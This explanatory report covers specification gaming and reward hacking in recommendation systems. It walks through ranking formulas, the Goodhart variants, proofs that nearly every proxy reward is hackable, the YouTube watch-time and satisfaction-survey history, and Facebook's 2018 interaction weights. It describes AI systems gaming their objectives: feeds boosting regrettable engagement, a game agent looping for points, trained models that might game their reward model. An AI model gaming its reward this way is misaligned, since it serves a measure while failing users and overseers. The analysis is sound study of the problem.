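# Specification gaming and reward hacking in deployed recommendation systems, and how outsiders can detect them

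## How a feed is ranked and how its target can go wrong

A recommendation system is software that selects a few items to show each person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Social media companies use such systems to fill their feeds, including the "For You" pages of TikTok and X, YouTube's home page and Facebook's main feed. Engineers give the system a quantity to maximise that computers can record for every user and every post, such as clicks, replies or minutes of viewing. They hope that a feed that does well on this quantity will also achieve things that are much harder to record, such as leaving people glad they opened the app and avoiding harm to public debate.

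People sometimes click on things they regret clicking on and argue at length with posts they would rather not have seen, and a system built to maximise clicks and replies will supply more of both. AI safety researchers call such failures specification gaming or reward hacking, and economists know a related principle as Goodhart's law. Feeds are hard to study from outside the companies. Edelson (2025) points out in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that the public sees almost nothing of a platform's workings except the final output, which keeps changing.

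### From a billion posts to a ranked list

Scoring every post on the platform each time a user opens the app would take too long, so the system first uses a fast, rough search to pick a few hundred candidates, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. On X, some candidates come from accounts the user follows, and others come from a platform-wide search for posts that match the user's past activity. Filters then remove duplicates, posts by blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.

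Next, a trained model estimates how likely this user is to do various things with each remaining post: like it, reply to it, share it, watch it to the end. The logic is simple enough. The model looks at how similar users behaved towards similar posts, and its main evidence of similarity is again past behaviour. The system turns the estimates into a ranking score, the number by which it orders the posts:

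score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

To score a post, the system multiplies the predicted probability of each user action by that action's weight and adds the results. X (2026) gives this formula in the description of its published ranking code, with fifteen predicted actions. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights in X's formula, so a post that users would probably report moves down. At Facebook, a model learned the probabilities from data while people set the weights by hand.

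An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.005 = 0.195. An insulting post about a politician has a 3% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a report, so it scores 0.03 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.33 and ranks first. If the company then cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 3, the photo scores 0.125 and the insulting post 0.05, so the photo ranks first even though the posts, the user and the predictions haven't changed.

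After scoring, the system marks down repeated posts by one author, since a single favourite account could otherwise fill the screen. It then takes the top of the list and removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. The company records how the user responds and trains the next version of the model on that record. The predictions work in the aggregate but are not especially good for any one person. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

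Retraining uses people's responses to posts the system chose to show, so its earlier choices partly determine what it learns. It has no data on how people would have responded to posts that nobody saw. People also pay more attention to the top of a list whatever appears there, so engineers have to work out how much a post's clicks were due to its content and how much to its position.

It also means that the system drifts. Drift is a change over time in what a system does, caused by retraining, new settings, new content or changed users, and it can happen even when the code stays the same. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan argues that training data matters much more than code, so two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Small changes to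 settings can also have large effects. When Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network, reducing the chance that users would see it by 10% barely changed its reach, but reducing it by 20% cut its reach tenfold.

### Proxies and gaming

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal its designers, users or the public care about. In feeds the usual proxy is engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Companies use engagement because they can tell at once whether a person clicked. They may care about revenue, contented users or civic life, but nobody has a good way to tell how showing one post to one person will affect any of these.

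Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective while defeating its purpose. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a boat in a racing video game that learned to collect points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, instead of finishing the race. It also gives an example that involves no computer, in which handlers gave a captive dolphin fish for bringing them litter. The dolphin began storing litter in a corner of its pool and tearing off small pieces, which earned it more fish.

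Rudner and Toner distinguish between what the designer wants (the ideal specification), the objective the designer writes down (the design specification) and what the system does once people are using it (the revealed specification). In a feed, the formula and its weights belong to the design specification. The revealed specification is what users see on their screens, and only this one can be observed by an outsider without help. Rudner and Toner worry most about slow, subtle mistakes that testing misses and that may show up only after years or at very large scale. Their examples include social media.

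Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained with reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In reward hacking, the measured reward rises while the intended outcome gets worse. A feed that only predicts user actions and adds up the predictions does not use reinforcement learning, but some newer recommenders do, and a second trained model (a reward model) supplies their reward.

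### What happens at the top of the list

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary statistics in 1975. The best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, a 2020 paper, summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways this can happen, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

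Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. Suppose a post's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. The score then has variance 2, half of which comes from true value, so the best estimate of a post's true value is half its score. A post that scores 3 has a true value of 1.5 on average, and the other 1.5 is luck. Selecting posts with high scores therefore selects for luck as well as quality, and the selected posts will on average be worth less than their scores.

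This is the mildest form of the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount for the noise. If the noise is equally large for every post, discounting does not change the order of the feed, because halving every score leaves the same posts on top.

Noise can also have a heavy tail, which makes enormous errors rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares normal noise with heavy-tailed noise of the same variance, keeping the true value as before. The heavy-tailed noise follows a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density falls off only as the inverse fourth power of the error's size for large errors.

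| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal noise | Expected true value, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two cases look the same at a score of 3 but very different at 10. Here, a true value of 5 is so improbable that a freak error is the more likely explanation for a score of 10, and the post is probably mediocre. The order of the feed is also wrong, because the system will show the post scoring 10 before the post scoring 3, which is probably better.

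Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They select everything that scores above a cutoff and then raise the cutoff. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of the selected items falls back to that of an item picked at random. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without bound. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the same question, advises against optimising too hard in the first case but sees no need to hold back in the second.

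*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for how selective a system can safely be when its measure has thick-tailed errors. Even with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, being more selective than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely takes a correlation of about 0.99995, and feeds are much more selective than that.

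These proofs cannot settle whether the errors in real ranking scores have heavy tails, which is an empirical question. Attention is lopsided: Narayanan cites a finding that the most viewed video of a TikTok account has on average 64 times the views of its median video. But views reflect quality as well as error, so this is only suggestive. The proofs also assume that error is independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation without that assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that dependence can make matters worse. If the worst items have the largest errors, as one might expect with bait, raising the measure can lower the goal without limit.

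The remaining three mechanisms do not depend on noise. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system out of the range in which the measure and the goal were related. An hour of viewing may well mean that someone enjoyed themselves, but nine hours may not. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but the measure does not cause the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the measure deliberately. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* applies this to adversaries in general, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies it to the trained system itself and considers the models in its own experiments too weak to game the measure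 this way.

Feedback from users adds a difficulty that tests on old data will miss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a toy recommender whose simulated user has a fixed underlying taste but gets used to whatever the system serves. The pre-launch test models the taste correctly but underestimates the habituation. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the test score and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest test score scored 986 on the true goal, while another setting would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a good overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the setting a company picks will do well on the true goal.

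### Almost every proxy is hackable

One might hope to find a proxy that cannot go wrong in this way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (For a feed, the actions would be the posts it could show.) Write J(π) for the reward that policy π collects on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

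J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. If there is no such change, the pair is unhackable, and optimising the proxy can never lower the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, which is worse for the owner. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is still incomplete because it omits the kitchen, but it is safe because the robot will never prefer a result that the owner values less.

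It is safe because the robot can only clean whole rooms or leave them, which gives it eight policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. Once all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random between actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both put all policies in the same order or if one is constant and so ranks nothing. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy does each thing, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviour. If two directions differ at all, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. With only a few policies available, the robot may not be able to make that change. Considering only policies that already do nearly as well as possible does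 not help, since there is still room for the small change.

A feed's engagement score is hackable if it ranks policies at all differently from the true goal and the system is free enough in what it can do. Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, so hackability is not evidence of wrongdoing. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a trivial reversal that no training process would ever find counts the same as a disastrous one. Finding out whether a given feed has made things worse, and by how much, requires measurement.

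Early success proves little, even when it is measured. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and true reward rose together for a while, until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising. In one set of these experiments, by Pan and colleagues, optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### Who exploits the proxy, and whose goal it misses

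In the cases so far, the training process exploits the proxy by finding whatever raises the number. Narayanan gives the example of advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so if one person in a thousand clicks on the fungus out of morbid curiosity, the system records a success without recording anyone's disgust.

Advertisers noticed and made more such pictures. People who make content can exploit a proxy without touching the system, by learning what it promotes. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate the platform after it lifted its length limit. Narayanan suspects the two are connected. The company that runs a platform can also exploit a measure that it reports to advertisers, regulators or the public. If it has promised to halve the views of harmful videos,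 it can meet that target by removing the videos or by narrowing its definition of harmful. The remedy depends on who or what is exploiting the measure, because retraining may correct the optimiser's behaviour but won't correct a misleading quarterly report.

The word "gaming" is also ambiguous, because it implies that somebody's purpose was defeated, and the company, its users and the public may have different purposes. The company may want revenue and returning users. Users may want to hear from friends or go to bed on time. The public, to the extent that it has a common view, may want children protected and elections left alone. A feed that keeps people scrolling past midnight can fully serve the company's purpose while failing users and the public, in which case there is no gaming to detect from the company's point of view.

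Rudner and Toner say the ideal specification of a social media recommender is "presumably" to maximise engagement without radicalising anyone. Their diagnosis of misspecification depends on this charitable guess about what the companies want. If an executive did not care about radicalisation, the system would be well specified and still harm people, a possibility Rudner and Toner acknowledge in general terms.

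Users' intentions are also unclear, because the evidence from their clicks can conflict with their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want when asked. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter, found that users did not prefer the political tweets the platform's algorithm selected for them. Anyone who accuses a feed of gaming its objective should therefore name the goal and whose goal it is, though much of the public argument about algorithms omits this.

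### What an outside check needs

To check whether a feed meets an agreed standard, an outsider needs a stated limit, a measurable outcome, access to the evidence and the chance to repeat the measurement. For example, an outsider could test the limit "At most 1% of the videos recommended in any week to accounts registered as under 18 may promote extreme dieting", given an agreed way of classifying videos. No measurement could show that a company had missed an aim as broad as "The feed should not harm teenagers".

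An auditor testing it would need about 2,300 recommendations from each week to tell a week at 1% from a week at 2%, with the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change. The auditor would need more if the recommendations came from a handful of accounts, because the videos recommended to one account resemble each other. The test also has to be repeated, because drift means that a clean result in March may not hold in later months.

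According to Narayanan's summary, *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) lists documentation, data, code and research as kinds of access. Documentation can show some of how a feed works. Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy used dozens of patents, academic papers, leaked design documents and company blog posts to compare how five platforms set up their feeds. For detecting a failure, though, it helps to distinguish access to outputs, data, experiments, code and the trained model.

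Outputs are what appears on the screen. An auditor can collect them with test accounts, which scroll through the feed on a script, or through data donation, in which real users hand over a record of what the platform showed them. Both methods can show which videos a feed served to which accounts, and both can technically work without the company's consent, but they seldom reveal why the videos appeared. Test accounts have a further weakness, because a feed that adapts to behaviour will adapt to the script's behaviour rather than a person's.

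Data from the company's own records covers far more users and includes what they did, but it still doesn't separate cause from effect. A log of what people watched on YouTube is consistent both with the claim that the algorithm pushes people into increasingly extreme material and with the claim that they seek it out themselves. Narayanan thinks both claims are mistaken to look for a single cause, since users and the algorithm respond to each other.

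A company can isolate the effect of a feed by randomly assigning users to two versions of it, since any systematic difference between the groups then comes from the feed. A control group that stays on an older or simpler feed can serve the same purpose for as long as the company maintains it. But creators will not change what they make for a version that 1% of users see, so a small experiment is of little use for predicting how a platform will look once everyone has adapted.

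Code shows which signals go into the ranking and in what order the steps occur, but not what the system has learned. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, the release lacked the trained models, the data needed to train them and most of the code for training the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts. Twitter had to publish the ranking weights separately because staff changed them too often to keep them in the code. The role of the company's Grok model in X's later release remains unclear, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*.

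An auditor with the trained model and realistic inputs could change one thing at a time, such as a weight or a word in a post, and see how the ranking changes. The standard objection to releasing the model is privacy, since it learned from what individual users did, and Narayanan accepted that objection in Twitter's case. But X's May 2026 release includes a small pre-trained model that outsiders can run. Even the full model would not show how users and creators respond to the feed, and the company would replace it at the next retraining.

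## YouTube: clicks, watch time and satisfaction surveys

YouTube's recommendation system first favoured videos that attracted clicks, then videos that kept people watching, and later also videos that people rated highly in surveys. The company made these changes after finding that people will click on or sit through videos they do not much like. Most of the public evidence about the changes comes from YouTube, which chose the measures, ran the tests and announced the results.

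### From clicks to minutes

When YouTube began building recommendations in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on one big "Trending" page for everyone. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, recalled in YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that not many people watched those videos. Search ranked videos mainly by hits and likes, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012). The company wanted people to find videos they would enjoy, but it counted views, which began with a click.

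A click shows what a viewer expects of a video before watching it, so creators could earn clicks with just a title and a thumbnail (the still picture that advertises a video). Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a thumbnail that seems to promise it and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next two videos are also of fans talking. By the time the viewer finds the footage, they have produced several views, whereas someone who found it straight away would have produced one.

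*YouTube search, now optimized for time watched* announced that YouTube had begun optimizing its suggestions for watch time in March 2012 and its search ranking that October. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told creators that the old features had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. In September, after testing the effect on watch time, YouTube (2012) extended custom thumbnails to more of its partners, but not to everyone.

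The new target was how much viewing time a video added to the whole visit, including whatever the viewer watched next. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. It also wanted revenue and growth, and pointed out that the average household still watched several hours of television a day. Watch time is a good proxy for the company's goal because more viewing means more advertising, but it is a good proxy for the viewer's goal only if people who watch longer are happier.

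Some creators had already begun making their videos shorter so that viewers would watch a larger percentage of each one, while others made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic would necessarily work, because a comedy sketch that drags on loses its audience, but it gave no figures to support this prediction. A video can also hold people by delaying what its title promised, which adds watch time without making viewers happier.

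### Clickbait and quality in one model

A measure that works well on existing videos may work badly on the videos people make once they know about it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study this with a model in which several creators compete for one recommendation. Each creator makes one video and chooses how much quality (q) and how much gaming (g) to put into it. Quality stands for effort that viewers like, and gaming for tricks that attract engagement but annoy them. In the simplest version:

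engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + γg

viewer's benefit = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the effort gaming takes relative to quality. It lies between 0 and 1, so raising engagement takes less effort through gaming than through quality. The viewer's tolerance for gaming is t, and α is the benefit to the viewer of a video made with no effort. The platform discards any video whose benefit to the viewer is below zero and shows the one with the highest engagement among the rest. A creator gains 1 if the video is shown, and the effort of making it is subtracted from the creator's payoff either way.

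Gaming takes little effort, so a creator would prefer to rely on it alone. But too much of it pushes the viewer's benefit below zero, and the video then has no chance of keeping the viewer. The creator has to add just enough quality to prevent this, which is g/t − α, or zero if that number is negative. With t = 1 and α = 1, a video with gaming of 1.2 needs quality of 0.2, and one with gaming of 1.6 needs quality of 0.6. Clickbait and quality therefore rise together, so the best-made videos also have the most lurid titles.

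In equilibrium, where no creator gains by changing strategy alone, creators choose at random how far to go along this line, because a rival could beat any predictable choice by going slightly further. The table shows averages for the video that the viewer sees, calculated from the model's equilibrium formulas for two creators and identical viewers, again with t = 1 and α = 1.

| How the platform ranks | Quality | Gaming | Viewer's benefit |
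|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, gaming is free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, gaming costs half as much as quality (γ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Making gaming more expensive lowers quality from 0.67 to 0.14. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so no creator will spend more than that, and money spent on gaming cannot be spent on quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their metrics, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. But when gaming is expensive, creators also do less of it, and the last column shows that viewers in this example end up slightly better off despite the worse videos. Anyone who argues for publishing the metric should therefore say whether the aim is to improve quality or to make viewers better off.

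Immorlica and colleagues prove that when viewers are identical and α is above zero, random recommendations are better for viewers than either kind of engagement ranking. Creators have no reason to make an effort under random recommendations, so viewers get plain videos worth 1 to them, whereas competition for engagement leads creators to use tricks that remove nearly all of that benefit. If α is zero or negative, viewers get no benefit from either method. With two kinds of viewer, either method can be better, as they show in a version of the model based on watch time.

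The model leaves out matching people to subjects, which is most of what a recommender is for on a site with billions of videos. Its viewers differ only in how much gaming they tolerate, so a random video is never about the wrong subject or in a language they do not speak. The model's platform also removes everything viewers would refuse to watch before it picks at random. The model therefore does not show that YouTube's viewers would be happier with random videos.

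The result that clickbait and quality rise together depends on viewers refusing bad videos. In the basic model, viewers can judge a video before watching it, but clickbait prevents this. For the years when YouTube counted clicks, Immorlica and colleagues reinterpret refusal as quitting the site. People may put up with many bad videos before they quit, and the longer they do, the less quality creators need to supply. The general proof also requires viewers to be identical and gaming to take creators some effort or money.

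Immorlica and colleagues looked for the pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using the anger of a tweet's author as a measure of gaming and the tweet's number of favourites as a measure of quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support because the correlations are small and favourites are themselves a form of engagement, so the correlation may just mean that angry tweets attract more of them.

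### Asking viewers what they thought

Ranking by quality alone gives the best result in the table, but a platform cannot observe quality directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest collecting occasional feedback from users as a noisy substitute, and YouTube does something similar. Goodrow writes that YouTube does not want people to regret their viewing, and that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

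YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and asks those who give a low or high rating why. It calls the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars "valued watchtime". This measure penalises videos that hold people's attention without pleasing them, but it still rewards length. If a viewer finishes a ten-minute video and gives it five stars, it earns ten valued minutes, while a padded twenty-minute version that the viewer finishes and gives four stars earns twenty.

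YouTube kept using watch time after it introduced surveys. When Fortune (2019) asked about new internal metrics, YouTube said it used many and would not say whether it had abandoned watch time. In 2021 Goodrow still listed clicks and watch time as signals, along with survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes. He also said YouTube sometimes overrules all of these signals. For example, a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube does not want to recommend it. It trains classifiers on human evaluators' judgements to find such "borderline" videos and rank them lower.

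In one of these interventions, in 2015, YouTube demoted sensational tabloid videos that it had noticed on home pages. According to Goodrow, watch time over two and a half months was 0.5% higher than it would have been without the change. This suggests that the ranking was not good even at maximising watch time, apparently because it favoured videos that gained minutes in the short run but lost slightly more later.

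YouTube's current help page says the algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Todd Beaupré, who is in charge of growth and discovery at YouTube, said in 2025 that the company wants to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending" (Search Engine Journal, *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025*, 2025). In an interview that YouTube published on 1 September 2026, he described the objective as long-term value, judged by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered value. He said that no single metric was a good indicator of value and that the weight of each metric varies between people, and for the same person over time. Viewing time may count for more on a television and a like for more on a phone.

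Return visits also measure behaviour, and people return to habits they would like to break. Creators still have reasons to seek more watch time. PPC Land, a trade publication that summarised the interview, notes that YouTube's tool for testing titles picks the one with the most watch time per impression. From February 2027, new creators will need 8,000 hours of qualifying watch time, or 20 million qualifying views of short videos, to join the programme that shares advertising revenue. A creator who pads a video may be trying to reach these thresholds rather than to rank higher.

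### Predicting answers that nobody gave

Very few viewers fill in YouTube's surveys, so the company trains a model on the answers it gets and uses it to predict how everyone else would have rated each video. It tests the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data.

The first difficulty is that people who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them. Suppose YouTube shows a survey to 500 fans of a channel and 500 casual viewers. Of the fans, 80% are satisfied and 10% answer. Of the casual viewers, 30% are satisfied and 2% answer. YouTube then receives 50 answers from fans, 40 of them favourable, and 10 from casual viewers, 3 of them favourable. Satisfaction appears to be 72%, although only 55% of the 1,000 viewers are satisfied.

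The usual remedy, inverse propensity weighting, weights each answer in inverse proportion to the chance of getting it. Each fan's answer then counts 10 times and each casual viewer's 50 times, which brings the estimate back to 55%. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Google researchers, reports that ranking by predictions corrected for response rates raised satisfaction in live experiments. *USM* (2024), a paper from another platform, describes training a separate model to predict who will submit a survey and using its output for the weights.

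Weighting works only if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. If satisfied casual viewers are more likely to answer than dissatisfied ones, so that six of the group's ten answers are favourable instead of three, the weighted estimate rises to 70% while the true figure is still 55%. YouTube's check against held-back answers cannot reveal this error, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that randomly assigning users to two versions of a feed does not remove the problem either, because a new feed can change who answers as well as how satisfied users are.

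People also tend to give higher ratings to channels they know, so a model that learns from the ratings keeps recommending those channels. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that YouTube now uses, which divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos equally familiar to the viewer. If a video from a favourite channel has a predicted rating of 4.4 and such videos average 4.4, it scores 1.0. A video from an unknown channel scores higher, at 1.2, if its predicted rating is 3.6 and the average for such videos is 3.0.

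Ren and colleagues report that people then spent a larger share of their time on videos new to them, while total viewing held steady. The size of the effect is unclear because several of the estimates in their comparison lie outside their own confidence intervals. The correction also treats the whole difference in ratings between familiar and unfamiliar channels as bias, but people may rate a familiar channel highly because they like it, which is presumably why it became familiar.

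The wording and timing of the question matter too. Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Surveys Without Questions*, complain that satisfaction surveys capture a single moment and often cannot be traced to a particular interaction. YouTube avoids the second problem by asking about one video, but it may therefore miss regret about a whole evening of watching, such as Goodrow's. Someone could honestly give four stars to each of twelve videos and still wish the next morning that they had stopped after two.

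Even if survey answers are unbiased, valued watch time can't be calculated from separate predictions of watch time and satisfaction, because it also depends on whether the satisfied viewers are the ones who watched longer. Suppose half the viewers of a repair video watch for two minutes, the other half watch for ten, and only one of these groups is satisfied. Average viewing time is six minutes and the chance of satisfaction is 50%, whichever group it is. But the video produces five valued minutes per viewer if the satisfied viewers are the ones who stayed, and only one if they are the ones who found their answer and left.

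Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*, explain that recommenders usually predict each action separately and so lose information about how actions relate to each other. They added predictions for pairs of actions, such as a click together with a save, to the models behind YouTube's notifications, home page and list of videos to watch next. The predictions then go to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

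Satisfaction models also rely heavily on the behavioural signals they are supposed to correct. Ratings are so scarce that most methods still fill the gaps with behavioural proxies, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). If a model has learned mainly that people who finish videos tend to like them, ranking by its predictions will resemble ranking by completion. The videos with the highest predicted ratings will also tend to be overrated, which is regressional Goodhart again.

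### What outsiders could check

In 2012 outsiders could see view counts. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that YouTube's monthly views had been falling since January, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. This broadly fits the company's account, and Goodrow later put the immediate drop in views at 20%. Commentators had little other evidence. candlerblog's *Stats vs. Story* (10 August 2012) quoted YouTube's explanation to creators and made fun of its advice.

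The two accounts conflict on the most important point, total viewing time. YouTube said that it rose immediately, and Softpedia said that it fell. If views drop by 20%, the average view has to become 25% longer to keep the total level, and an increase from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes is only 17%. This doesn't show that YouTube was wrong, because the figures may cover different periods or count different things. The company may also have compared users on the new ranking with a control group on the old one, in which case viewing could rise relative to the control group while falling overall. Outsiders had no access to such a comparison. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports YouTube's claim that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of that growth was due to the ranking.

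The move towards satisfaction was harder to check because survey answers never appear on a public page. The Mozilla Foundation cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers to argue that YouTube still prioritises engagement over satisfaction. YouTube says it uses both, so the disagreement is about how much weight each gets, and a 2019 paper cannot establish the current weights. An outside test of YouTube's short videos, *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), found that differences of between 3 and 60 seconds in watch time led to large and lasting differences in recommendations. Watch time evidently still matters there, but the test does not show how much survey answers matter by comparison.

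To check the satisfaction claim, an auditor would need the survey questions, the response rates for different groups of viewers and a comparison of the model's predictions with held-back answers. The auditor would also need to get answers from some of the viewers who ignored the survey, because the model is most likely to be wrong about them. YouTube could presumably arrange this, since it runs hundreds of experiments at any time, according to Beaupré. His 2026 interview came with no supporting data, and the interviewer was a YouTube employee.

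Outsiders cannot check YouTube's figures on borderline videos either, because YouTube both decides which videos are borderline and counts the views. Goodrow reported that demotion had led to a 70% drop in US viewing of recommended borderline videos from channels people did not subscribe to. He also reported that YouTube aimed to keep views of borderline videos from recommendations below 0.5% of all views.

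On 24 August 2026 YouTube changed its public view count to register a view from the first frame in every format, PPC Land reports, which raises the totals without anyone watching more. A researcher who repeated Softpedia's comparison across that date would find more views and fewer minutes per view, the reverse of the 2012 pattern, even if the recommendations had not changed.

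## Facebook: the 2018 "meaningful social interactions" ranking and the internal documents about it

In January 2018 Facebook (now Meta) changed the ranking of its News Feed to favour posts that would get people to interact with each other. It called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Within a year employees had evidence that the measure also rewarded angry and divisive posts. The public learned of this evidence only in September 2021, through documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

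### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands, as Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the feed.

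Facebook also had a reason for the change that it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the Wall Street Journal article that first described the MSI documents, reports that staff feared users might eventually leave. Data scientists never worked out why the numbers had fallen, though they suspected that professionally made video was partly responsible.

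The two reasons are compatible as long as people comment because they enjoy talking to their friends. But an argument between strangers also produces comments, which helps with the company's problem without doing much for anyone's well-being.

### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook gave each kind of interaction a weight in points. The table shows the weights for the first half of 2018, from a December 2017 internal note that Metz describes in the CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Hagey and Horwitz give the same figures except for event invitations.

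| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units, even if it was an insult. "Congratulations!" was too short to count. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger therefore earned the post 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, which was more than it earned from a friend's heart reaction if the multiplier for friends was 1.

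Facebook chose these weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Yet the type could change an interaction's points thirtyfold, while coming from a stranger reduced them by about two-thirds. Many respondents also saw little value in having their posts reshared, since they saw a reshare as between the sharer and the sharer's friends. A reshare without text still earned five times as many points as a like.

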